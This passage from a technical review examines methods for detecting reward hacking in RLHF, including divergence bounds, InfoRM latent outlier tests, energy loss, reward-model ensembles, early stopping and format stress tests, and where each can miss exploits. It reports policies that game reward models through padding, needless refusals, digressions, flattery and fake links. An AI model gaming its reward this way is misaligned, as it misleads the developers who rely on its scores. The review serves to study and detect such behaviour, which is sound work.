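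If the right-hand side is positive, the gold score must have improved. Suppose ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 1. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a gold gain of at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6 ≈ 0.17. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the bound is −0.5, so the gold score may have risen or fallen. The test can therefore confirm that a policy improved, but it can't show that the policy exploited the reward model.

χ² divergence is more sensitive to rare exploits than KL is. The earlier one-in-a-million exploit, which raised the average score by 1 point for only 0.08 nats of KL, has a χ² of about 100. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary shift of the whole distribution by 1 point has a KL of 0.5 nats and a χ² of 1.7. A correlation above 0.65 is enough to clear the ordinary shift, but clearing the exploit would require a correlation above 0.995.

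The test can no longer rule out exploitation after a modest amount of training. An ordinary shift of 3 points has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, but its χ² is about 8,100. Ruling out exploitation there would require a correlation above 0.999, which no real reward model is likely to have. Kwa and colleagues add that measuring KL on visited states instead of actions does not fix KL's weakness with heavy-tailed errors.

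Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the bound by considering the worst gold score compatible with a given correlation. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy and g is the proxy gain, their version is:

gold gain ≥ ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − g² )

This bound subtracts the distance that the proxy gain required, so only the excess distance lowers the guaranteed gain. With ρ = 0.6, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.17 to 0.19. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, g² > (1 − ρ²) · χ², so as a yes-or-no test the new bound passes the same policies as the old one.

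Both tests need a value for ρ. A developer could estimate it before training by having people rate some of the starting model's answers. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it, so they instead tried several values for each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, with 0.4 for the chatbot. At 0.4, a policy passes only if its proxy gain is at least 92% of √χ².

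The distance is also hard to measure in environments with many states. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculated χ² from its output. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained and that the resulting policies still entered states the reference policy never visited. More training reduced the problem, but their upper bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so making the bound ten times tighter takes 10,000 times as much data.

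### A better policy is also a distant one

A policy has to change in order to improve. The Cauchy-Schwarz step in the proof makes this exact, because applied to the proxy score alone it gives

proxy gain ≤ √χ²

A gain of 2 standard deviations therefore requires a χ² of at least 4, whether the gain is real or false. The trusted policy in Polynomaly is only moderately good, so a much better policy would also look anomalous. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize KL from the starting model for treating all deviations alike.

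The objection is even stronger for single answers. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, starts from the policy that maximises the usual objective with a KL penalty. For that policy,

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = e^(score/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer and a padded one equally often, and the reward model scores both at 3. The ideal policy then makes both more likely by exactly the same factor. How far the policy has moved on an answer depends only on its proxy score, so the distance contains no further information about quality. Real training never quite reaches this optimum, and the departures from it might be informative, but nobody should count on that.

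Replacing the trusted policy with a newer checkpoint keeps the distances small, but it has the same weakness as a moving baseline for scores. Someone therefore has to check each new reference policy.

Later work tries to use more than the size of the change. *GARDO* replaces the uniform penalty with a selective one that adapts during training, on the grounds that the proxy ranks many pairs of images correctly and needs no correction there. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the direction in which training moves a model's parameters. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the main directions of the updates changed substantially more in runs with exploitation than in clean runs. This method avoids part of the objection, because a good policy can in principle move far in a steady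 direction. It still needs a clean run for comparison, and learning a new skill might also change the direction.

Opryshko and colleagues do not use a reference policy. When a new experience brings a reward that the agent's learned reward model did not predict, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. An estimate of future reward, fitted to data without exploitation and then frozen, scores both copies. The agent learns from the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

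They tested this on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each, and the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Policies frozen after the initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so keeping the distance at zero would have been a poor way to stay safe. For the robots, data from random actions was enough to fit the first estimate. For the gridworlds, they had to build a version of each environment with the exploit removed, which a developer can do only for a known exploit.

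## Do exploiting answers look unusual inside the reward model?

If a correct answer and a padded one have the same score, the distance between two policies may not distinguish them. But before a reward model computes a score, it turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and answers with the same score can have very different vectors. If exploiting answers have vectors unlike any the starting model's answers had, a developer could use the vectors to detect them.

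The most developed detector of this kind uses InfoRM, a reward model that Yuchun Miao and others describe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024), linked overoptimization to outliers inside the reward model and measured these outliers with a Cluster Separation Index. The newer paper replaces this index with a statistical test.

### A reward model that discards information

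An ordinary reward model's vectors contain a great deal that has no bearing on which answer people prefer, such as the topic. InfoRM computes the score from a short latent vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and its training puts a price on the information in that vector. The goal is:

maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

X stands for the answers, S for their latent vectors and Y for the labeller's choice. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the information the vectors carry about the choice, and the second is the information they carry about the answers beyond that. β sets how strongly this extra information is penalised, and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Information theorists call this trade-off an information bottleneck.

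Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM maximises an approximation. For each entry of the latent vector, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, then draws the entry at random from that normal distribution. For each pair of answers, training maximises:

log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) − β · ( cost(chosen) + cost(rejected) )

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The cost of an answer is the KL divergence of its latent distribution from a standard normal distribution, and each entry contributes:

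½ · ( m² + s² − 1 − log s² )

An entry that doesn't depend on the answer has m = 0 and s = 1, and adds no penalty. An entry that records the topic, with m at 2 or −2 and s at 0.5, adds a penalty of 2.3 nats per answer, or 0.46 per pair at β = 0.1, the value that gave the best results. A random guess has a prediction loss of 0.69, so the entry would have to remove two thirds of that loss to offset its penalty. Both answers to a prompt have the same topic, so recording it doesn't help to predict the choice, and training should remove it. In principle, the penalty should also shrink the free constant c(x).

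Although InfoRM discards information, it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model, or more accurate. On new comparisons of the kind it was trained on, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the ordinary model's for three of four language models, and higher for the fourth. On RewardBench, a public test with other kinds of comparisons, it was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate.

Answers can differ in many ways that don't affect their scores, and the bottleneck should remove most of these differences. An answer that still lies far from the rest therefore probably differs in something that does affect its score. Exploiting answers differ in this way by definition, and they often take a feature to an extreme.

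However, the bottleneck can't separate what people value from what merely predicts their choices, so the bias toward long answers may survive. Policies trained on InfoRM wrote shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, which suggests that the bottleneck weakens this bias but doesn't show that it removes it.

### The outlier test

The detector works as follows:

1. The starting model answers a set of prompts, and InfoRM converts each answer into a latent vector.
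2. The developer calculates the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.
3. During training, InfoRM converts each of the policy's answers into a latent vector s. The detector calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. The detector converts D² into a p-value, the probability that an answer from the starting model would lie at least as far from the mean. If the starting model's vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has entries.
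5. The detector reports the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

Suppose the vector has only two entries, which are uncorrelated, average zero and have variances of 4 and 1. For an answer at (1, 3):

D² = 1²/4 + 3²/1 = 9.25

With two entries, the p-value is e^(−D²/2), or about 0.0098, so the detector flags the answer. An answer at (3, 1) is the same straight-line distance from the mean, but its D² is 3²/4 + 1²/1 = 3.25. Its p-value is about 0.20, so the detector doesn't flag it. The starting model's answers vary twice as much in the first entry as in the second, so a value of 3 is much less unusual in the first.

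The covariance matrix also makes the test sensitive to unusual combinations of values. Suppose one entry tracks length and the other tracks substance, each with a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because the starting model's longer answers usually contain more substance. An answer 2 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 4.2 and a p-value of 0.12. An answer 2 standard deviations above average in length but 2 below in substance, which padding can produce, has a D² of 80 and a p-value of practically zero. Neither value is remarkable alone, but the starting model almost never combines them.

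Even in a healthy run, about 1% of the answers have p-values below 0.01 by chance. In a batch of 500, that is 5 answers, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If 2% of the policy's answers exploit the reward model and the detector catches them all, the count rises to about 15, which is 4.5 standard deviations above normal. If 1% of the answers exploit it, the count rises to about 10, which is easy to miss in a single batch.

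Unlike the variance and kurtosis of the scores, MOP stays high even when every answer uses the exploit, because it is always measured against the starting model.

### Tests on four language models

The InfoRM researchers tested the idea on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, then trained policies with PPO on prompts from the same collection. GPT-4 labelled the exploiting answers. One of them begins with sound advice on soil for cacti and wishes the user luck. It then explains at length how to move a succulent outdoors, which the user had not asked about.

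For all four models, the researchers compared answers on 15 datasets, including general instructions, safety prompts and questions with false premises. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploits consistently had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other answers, which mostly stayed close to the starting model's answers. The evidence consists of plots of the distances, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes a detector would make at a given threshold.

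The researchers also tracked MOP during training, on three datasets for all four models and on all 15 for Llama2-7B. When policies trained on an ordinary reward model, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply. MOP counts outliers, so the paper's observation that it rose as outliers appeared is true almost by definition. A better check is GPT-4's comparison of the policies with their starting models. The policies' win rates fell late in training, so the outliers did appear in runs that were going wrong.

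In these runs, the policy exploited an ordinary reward model, and InfoRM only analysed the answers. A developer could likewise keep an existing reward model for scoring and use InfoRM for analysis, but would have to run both models. There is less evidence for policies trained on InfoRM itself. On helpfulness prompts, their MOP stayed low and their win rates did not collapse, so there was little exploitation to detect. On harmlessness prompts, their win rates declined somewhat and a few outliers appeared. A policy that optimises InfoRM's score might also find exploits whose vectors lie among the normal ones, and a low MOP alone can't rule this out.

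The researchers compared three distances for one model and dataset, Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, and only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the exploits from the other answers. The groups overlapped heavily under the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, probably because vector entries that vary a lot contribute most of it. The cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was close to zero for nearly all the answers.

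The choice of reward model also mattered. In an ordinary reward model, the vectors were more scattered and many outliers were normal answers, so the researchers restrict MOP to InfoRM. They base this comparison on two-dimensional maps drawn with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances. The maps are a reason to doubt that the test would work in an ordinary reward model, but a direct comparison of error rates would be stronger evidence.

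### What GPT-4 counted as an exploit

GPT-4 was given a prompt and an answer and told to look for three faults: severe repetition, excessive caution about harmless requests and long digressions from the question. These are common exploits, but the list leaves out many others, such as flattery and false claims in a confident tone. An answer with one of the omitted exploits would normally count as healthy in the tests. The results therefore show that InfoRM separates answers with a few conspicuous faults from other answers. They give little evidence of whether it would detect exploits that nobody has described yet, which are the main reason to want a general anomaly detector.

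GPT-4 also labeled the answers without seeing their scores, so a repetitive answer counted as an exploit even if the reward model correctly gave it a low score. This probably matters little late in training, when most of the policy's habits exist because they raised the score. It could matter more early on, when some repetition or caution may come from the starting model.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same labelling method and reported more than 95% agreement between GPT-4 and people. This suggests that GPT-4 applied the list of faults correctly, but it doesn't show whether the list was complete. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the faults were. If nine in ten answers had none, a labeller who always answered "no" would agree with people 90% of the time.

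### Good answers can be outliers too

A large gain in score requires distance inside the reward model too, just as it does between policies. If the score is a weighted sum of the latent entries, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives:

(score − average score) / σ ≤ D

The average and the standard deviation σ are computed from the starting model's scores. An answer that scores 4 standard deviations above average must therefore have a D² of at least 16, whether or not its score is accurate. With two latent entries, the threshold for p = 0.01 is 9.2, so the detector would flag every such answer.

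With 128 entries, the detector can be more sensitive to a slight change in every entry than to a large change in one. The starting model's answers have an average D² of 128, and the threshold is about 168. Suppose the entries are uncorrelated and an exploit shifts one of them by 5 standard deviations, leaving the rest unchanged. This adds 25 to the average D², and the detector flags only about a fifth of the exploiting answers. If harmless drift instead shifts all 128 entries by half a standard deviation, this adds 32, and the detector flags about a third of the answers.

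InfoRM applies a further mapping to the latent vectors. This mapping preserves local differences and makes exploits easier to distinguish, so it may counteract some of this dilution. If it was chosen because it separated the three known faults, it may help less with new ones.

In these tests, normal answers from the trained policies stayed close to the starting model's, so improvement caused few false alarms. But the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained to hold better conversations, with one pass through the prompts. Training that teaches a model a new way of solving problems could change its answers far more.

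The paper's theory supports a more modest interpretation of the distance. It assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the latent entries and that the reward model learned the weights from comparisons between the starting model's answers. If the true weights are close to the learned ones, then, again by Cauchy-Schwarz:

error in the score, relative to the average answer ≤ c · D

The constant c depends on how precisely the comparisons determine the weights. The score of an answer close to the mean can have only a small error, while the score of a distant one may have a large error or none. On this interpretation, the developer should check an outlier's score before trusting it. The researchers use the same argument to justify using the distance as a penalty during training.

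These assumptions don't fully hold in practice. Real comparisons determine some weights much better than others, and InfoRM computes its score with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. The bound also assumes that the labellers' choices are a guide to the true weights. If people overrate long answers, the reward model can learn that preference very precisely, and c · D will be small even for an answer that the score seriously overrates.

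### The reference sample decides what is normal

The chi-squared test requires normally distributed vectors, and the starting model's vectors are only roughly so. The researchers therefore keep only the reference answers inside an ellipsoid that contains most of them. The test then works better, but the sample that defines normal behaviour no longer includes the starting model's own rare answers.

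Suppose 3% of the prompts ask for limericks, and the limericks have latent vectors far from those of all the other answers. The filter removes them from the reference sample. The unchanged starting model would then have a MOP of about 4%, from the 3% that are limericks and roughly 1% of the rest. A developer can check for this by running the detector on new answers from the starting model before training begins. A larger share of limericks later in training would raise MOP further, just as it raises the average score.

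The sample size matters too, because the test treats μ and Σ as known exactly. For vectors with 128 entries, Σ contains 8,256 separate numbers to estimate. Even if the vectors follow a normal distribution exactly, about 14% of new healthy answers have p-values below 0.01 when the developer estimates μ and Σ from 1,000 answers. With 10,000 answers, this falls to 1.4%. A developer with a small sample should therefore compare MOP with its measured value for the starting model, not with the theoretical 1%.

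### Energy loss in the policy

The policy also computes internal vectors, called hidden states, as it writes. Miao, Zhang and colleagues measure what happens to them in the policy's last layer. The "energy" of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, known as its L1 norm. The energy loss is:

ΔE = (energy entering the layer) − (energy leaving it)

If the state (3, −2, 1) enters and (1, −1, 2) leaves, the energies are 6 and 4, so the loss is 2. Real hidden states have thousands of entries. The researchers average the loss over all the tokens in an answer, which are the words and parts of words that the model writes one at a time.

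Energy loss in the last layer rose during reinforcement learning in all four models tested on dialogue and summarisation (Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B), largely because the energy leaving the layer fell. The answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploits had larger energy losses than the policy's other answers. Earlier layers sometimes showed a similar trend, but it varied more between models and datasets.

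Miao and colleagues attribute the pattern to answers becoming less relevant to the prompt. A policy that has learned to pad or refuse gives similar text whatever the question. They measured relevance by comparing how well a model could predict an answer with and without its context. Answers with very high energy loss depended less on the context in all three models they tested this way.

Their first theorem gives less support to this explanation than it seems to. It says that

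I(prompt; answer) ≤ E[ (ΔE + α)² ] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. If all these averages are over the same answers, α is simply minus the average energy loss. The expectation in the formula is then the variance of ΔE, and raising every answer's energy loss by the same amount leaves the bound unchanged.

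Miao and colleagues conclude that higher energy loss tightens the bound as long as ΔE is below −α. But −α is then the average energy loss, and exploits have unusually high losses, so they fall above this range. The researchers acknowledge that the effect there is an open question. Their observations fit better with a second theorem, which bounds relevance by the energy leaving the last layer. Both theorems give only upper bounds, so the measured link between energy loss and relevance is stronger evidence.

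Energy loss has the same drift problem as the average score when used as an alarm, because even the policy's normal answers lose more energy than the starting model's. The phenomenon is defined as an "excessive" increase in energy loss, but the definition gives no number, so a developer would need labelled exploits or earlier runs to set a threshold.

Low relevance to the prompt is also not the same as exploitation. A brief refusal may be the right response to many harmful requests, although it hardly depends on their wording. Flattery that repeats the user's mistaken belief can be exploitation, but it depends heavily on the prompt, so energy loss might well miss it.

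Monitoring energy loss adds little computation, because training already computes the hidden states. In their survey of detection methods, Wang and colleagues rate its overhead as low and that of information-bottleneck methods as medium. They also call energy loss a reliable signal, but tests on a few known faults can't justify that claim.

The energy-loss and latent-outlier signals seem to overlap. When Miao and colleagues limited the rise in energy loss during training, fewer of the policy's answers were outliers in InfoRM's latent space. Both signals probably respond to padding and needless refusals, so their agreement would be only weak evidence about other kinds of exploitation.

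### Other uses of internal vectors

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, gives the policy's hidden states to the reward model. They first compared these states in pairs of answers. Pairs with the same preference label had more similar states on average than pairs with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Answers with similar states also tended to get similar scores.

R2M adds to the reward model an attention module that combines the policy's last-layer states with the reward model's own vector for the answer. At first, the score depends only on the reward model's vector. The vector's weight then falls along a cosine curve, to a half by the middle of training and eventually to a set minimum. After each policy update, R2M retrains the new module and the scoring layer but leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged to save computation.

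R2M raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on summarisation, compared with the same training algorithm without it. With a correction for answer length, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.9% to 6.1%, so longer answers may explain part of the improvement.

R2M adapts the reward model but doesn't flag abnormal scores. Its results suggest that the policy's hidden states could help a detector, but answers with similar hidden states would also get similar scores if the reward model overrated them both. Retraining has a related weakness because R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, with no new human labels. If a padded answer scores highest, retraining teaches the reward model to favour padding even more.

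Other methods try to identify what is wrong with an outlier. Wang and colleagues describe two. In one, an auditor network learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal vectors while another model learns to produce them. The other, CausalRM by Yang and colleagues, divides a reward model's latent vector into a part for features that people value and a part for misleading ones such as length. A developer could then in principle see whether a rise in score came from length or from content, whereas MOP only counts unusual answers. But this requires the division to be right, and preference labels alone may not be enough to determine which part a feature belongs in if people choose longer answers both for their detail and for their length.

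## Can other measurements show that a gain is false?

A developer can also score the answers with a second method whose weaknesses differ from the reward model's. Both scores should rise if the answers have really improved, so a rise in the reward model's score alone may mean that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

How much a second measurement reveals depends on the errors it shares with the first. Suppose two reward models give an answer the scores

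r₁ = g + s + e₁

r₂ = g + s + e₂

Here g is the gold score, s is the error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors specific to each model. The gap r₁ − r₂ equals e₁ − e₂. Because s cancels, an exploit that inflates both scores equally adds nothing to the gap.

### Two reward models trained on separate data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies to raise the first model's score and used the second only to measure the result. The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's average score was higher, which the researchers interpret as overoptimization.

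They repeated the experiment with seven sizes of policy and reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained against a small reward model eventually gave answers that scored badly on the largest one. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, which left little room for padding. The scores may separate at a quite different point for policies that write long answers.

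Like the gap between proxy and gold scores, this gap can widen while the answers improve. Suppose that g has a variance of 1 across the starting model's answers, that s, e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 0.5, and that all four are independent and normally distributed. Selection that raises r₁ by 2 points then raises g by 1 point, s by 0.5 and e₁ by 0.5. The second model's score rises by only 1.5 points, so a gap of 0.5 opens even though the answers have improved. The gap also understates the error, since 1 of the 2 points gained on r₁ is false. A fall in the second score would be much better evidence of harm.

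The two reward models also need a common zero point. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This removes one constant per model but leaves the free constant c(x) for each prompt, so a change in the mix of prompts can still create a gap between the two models' scores. Subtracting each reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses to the same prompts would remove c(x).

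In these experiments, larger reward models gave bigger differences in score between good and bad policies. If the second model is smaller than the first, it may therefore show a smaller gain even when the policy has really improved.

Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same way, and their own labelling process could cause this. They did not expect the labellers to check facts, and the labellers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. When these comparisons are split randomly in half, both halves contain that preference, so both reward models can learn to overrate made-up links.

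### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble extends the idea to several reward models. For an answer with scores r₁ to r_k, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance:

disagreement = (1/k) · sum of (r_i − average score)²

The table gives invented scores for three answers, each with a gold score of 2.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
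| No model overrates it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| One model overrates it by 5 | 7.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.004 |
| All five overrate it by 5 | 7.0, 7.1, 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.004 |

Disagreement makes the second answer easy to identify, but it is exactly the same for the first and third answers, even though the third is the most overrated.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. When they trained a policy with PPO on the average of the five scores, disagreement among the models almost tripled. With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, disagreement started much higher and rose about 2.5 times. When they subtracted a multiple of the disagreement from the reward, disagreement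 rose by only about 20%, so optimizing the policy for the average score probably caused much of the increase.

Coste and colleagues did not measure how well disagreement identifies exploiting answers. Their setup also leaves out an important source of shared error, which is systematic bias in the labels relative to the gold score. The gold model supplied all the preference labels, and the wrong ones were wrong at random. If human labellers all prefer longer answers, the five reward models will probably all learn that preference.

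Shared errors limit what a bigger ensemble can achieve. With the variances from the earlier example, the error of the average score has a variance of

0.5 + 0.5/k

This is 1.0 for a single model, 0.6 for five and 0.51 for fifty. Adding members averages out their individual errors but does not reduce s.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested whether ensembles with more varied members would help. It compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for the final training on preferences with ensembles whose members came from language models pretrained with different seeds. Both types did better than single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining generalised better than the others. But several kinds of exploitation remained even with those, because all the members made similar errors. Changing the pretraining seed doesn't change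 the preference data, so similar errors are to be expected if some of them come from the labels.

Running five full reward models takes a lot of memory and computing, and several later methods try to reduce this. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared language model with several small output layers and takes the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a lightweight uncertainty estimate for a single reward model, because ensembles need extra memory and computing even when their members differ only in small added matrices (LoRA).

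Ensembles that need less compute may also be less varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that ensembles built with LoRA counter exploitation better than those that differ only in their output layers. This fits the argument about shared errors, because models that share nearly all their parameters have fewer ways to produce different scores.

Disagreement can also rise when a gain is real. If a policy learns a new way to solve a problem, its answers may be unfamiliar to every reward model, and the models' scores may differ widely even if their average is about right. The formula also counts differences between the members' free constants, which don't depend on the answer.

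In 2026, Shihab and colleagues compared several detectors on 1,200 examples labelled by people. Disagreement among reward models had an F1 of 0.687, compared with 0.534 for answer length alone and 0.734 for their own combination of detectors. A fuller table in the same paper has no row for reward model disagreement, but it lists 0.687 for an ensemble of language-model judges. Both figures may come from the same experiment, so it's unclear how well disagreement among ordinary reward models did.

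### Human comparisons

People can check a gain directly by comparing the model's replies. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two versions of a model at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. One point of reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The versions improved during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

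Exploitation was only one possible cause of this gap. The reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers' conversations consisted of replies from the two versions under test. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, much of the gap disappeared. A developer should therefore compare two measurements on the same conversations before blaming the policy for a difference.

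The Bradley-Terry formula can also exaggerate large gains. If B beats A by 2 points and C beats B by 2, the formula predicts that people will choose C over A 98% of the time. Human preferences may not add up this way, so the true share may be lower even if the policy isn't exploiting the reward model.

### Stopping after two falls in a row

A benchmark not used in training is cheaper than human comparisons. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The system stops a job when its evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the job's best checkpoint.

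The rule had a precision of 98.3%, a recall of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. A competing rule, which stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off, had a recall of 38.3% and a false positive rate of 24.7%.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test without a language model. They simulated 200 jobs at a time, 80% of them RLHF, and repeated this with five random seeds. In about 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score followed a curve based on the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues, peaking 55% to 75% of the way through and then falling. The researchers counted these jobs as exploitation. In the healthy ones, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The simulated exploitation therefore had the same pattern the rule is designed to detect, so the high precision and recall show little more than that moderate noise seldom hides this pattern.

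The comparison with the training loss is no more informative, because the simulator used the same loss curves for healthy and exploiting jobs. The reported false positive rates understate how often the loss rule stopped healthy RLHF jobs. A third rule stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point, so its false positive rate among healthy RLHF jobs should be 100%, but the reported rate is 64.5%. The researchers seem to have counted other kinds of fine-tuning among the healthy jobs. Dividing the reported rates by 0.645 corrects for this and gives about 2.3% for EvalStop and 38.3% for the loss rule. The loss rule thus stopped healthy and exploiting RLHF jobs equally often, which is no better than chance.

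Noise in the evaluation scores makes EvalStop less accurate. The table shows its performance as the standard deviation of the noise increases, for jobs whose scores eventually drop by 0.10 to 0.30.

| Noise | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

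A benchmark of about 280 pass/fail questions has a standard error of 0.03 when the policy gets half of them right. The simulated noise was independent from one evaluation to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms if the noise is correlated.

Healthy runs that stop improving would cause more false alarms. If the true score stays constant, three noisy measurements in a row will be in falling order one time in six. The chance of at least one pair of successive falls is 52% over six evaluations and 97% over twenty. Real training commonly levels off, but the simulator had no healthy runs that did. Requiring three successive falls would reduce these false alarms, but in the simulation it also cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, when about 92 jobs contained exploitation.

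The rule can act earlier when runs are evaluated more often. By default, the simulator evaluated RLHF jobs after every 15% of the run. At that interval, a score that peaks at 60% usually first falls at 75% and falls again at 90%, so the rule can recognise nearly every exploiting run but still stop many of them close to the end. With this default, the rule saved 9.9% of the planned computing. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%, while evaluating every 30% reduced it to 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues do not give precision for these different settings. More frequent evaluation leaves less time for the true score to change between measurements, so noise should cause more false falls.

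A benchmark score can also fall when the model isn't exploiting the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse on a wide range of standard benchmarks, which may have been a side effect of learning conversation rather than the result of a flaw in the reward model. Exploitation can also go undetected if the benchmark shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, because padding then raises both scores.

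### Changing the format or the content

The Evaluator Stress Test doesn't need a separate scorer. It changes an answer and measures how the original scorer responds. Shihab and colleagues developed it after the detectors for games and robots in their earlier paper, and tested it on language models. For each answer, it works as follows:

1. The scorer, which can be a reward model or a judge, rates the original answer.
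2. A program makes five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. Their length stays within 5% of the original.
3. It makes five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.
4. Automatic checks compare the meaning of each version with that of the original.
5. The scorer rates the versions that pass, and the program calculates how much the score has dropped on average for each type of change.

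If F is the drop after format changes and C is the drop after content changes, then:

G = F / (F + C)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose an answer scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 7.4 and its reworded versions average 7.8. Then F is 0.6, C is 0.2 and G is 0.75. Shihab and colleagues flag an answer if G exceeds 0.6, the threshold that worked best on labelled examples.

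The ratio G can be misleading when both drops, F and C, are small. If F is 0.02 and C is 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test flags the answer, although neither change affected the score much. This may happen often, because the content versions also have to keep the original meaning, so a good scorer should give them nearly the same score as the original. C is then close to zero, which makes G very sensitive to noise in F.

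G can also fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1. In the paper's example of exploitation, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, so G is 1.6. The judge gave this answer 8.2 out of 10 and people gave it 5.1, so the flag was right. However, the formula needs a rule for negative values. In the example of real improvement, F is 0.08, C is 0.15 and G is 0.35.

Adding formatting to answers and removing it test different things. Shihab and colleagues report that adding bullets and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, which shows that the judge has a bias a policy could exploit. To show that a policy has already exploited it, a developer needs to remove formatting from the policy's answers and see the score drop.

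### The theorem behind the stress test

Shihab and colleagues also offer a guarantee. In plain words, if the test flags an answer, the scorer must overrate it by at least a certain amount, which grows with the effect of the content changes. With a threshold of 0.6, the bound is:

overrating ≥ 1.5 · C − allowance for imperfect rewriting

The allowance is up to 0.15, with a further deduction for mistakes by the automatic checks. If C is 0.2, the answer is overrated by at least 0.15 points. If C is 0.1 or less, the bound with the full allowance is zero or negative, so it doesn't show that the answer is overrated.

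The proof splits the overrating of the original answer into the drop F and the overrating of the reformatted version, then leaves out the second part. This is valid only if the scorer doesn't underrate the reformatted version. Suppose an answer deserves an 8 in either format, but the scorer gives the original, with bullet points, an 8 and the reformatted version, without them, a 5. Then F is 3, and if C is 0.5, G is 0.86. The bound implies that the scorer overrates the original by at least 0.6 points, but the original's score is correct. A high G therefore shows that the score depends on format, but a developer still has to find out which format the scorer gets wrong.

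### What the stress test detected

Shihab and colleagues ran experiments on summarisation, instruction following, refusals of unsafe requests and long answers with citations. They trained Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using RLHF or DPO, with either GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. Each of the 32 combinations of task, model size, training method and judge had ten checkpoints. Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of answers in total and found exploitation in about 17% of them.

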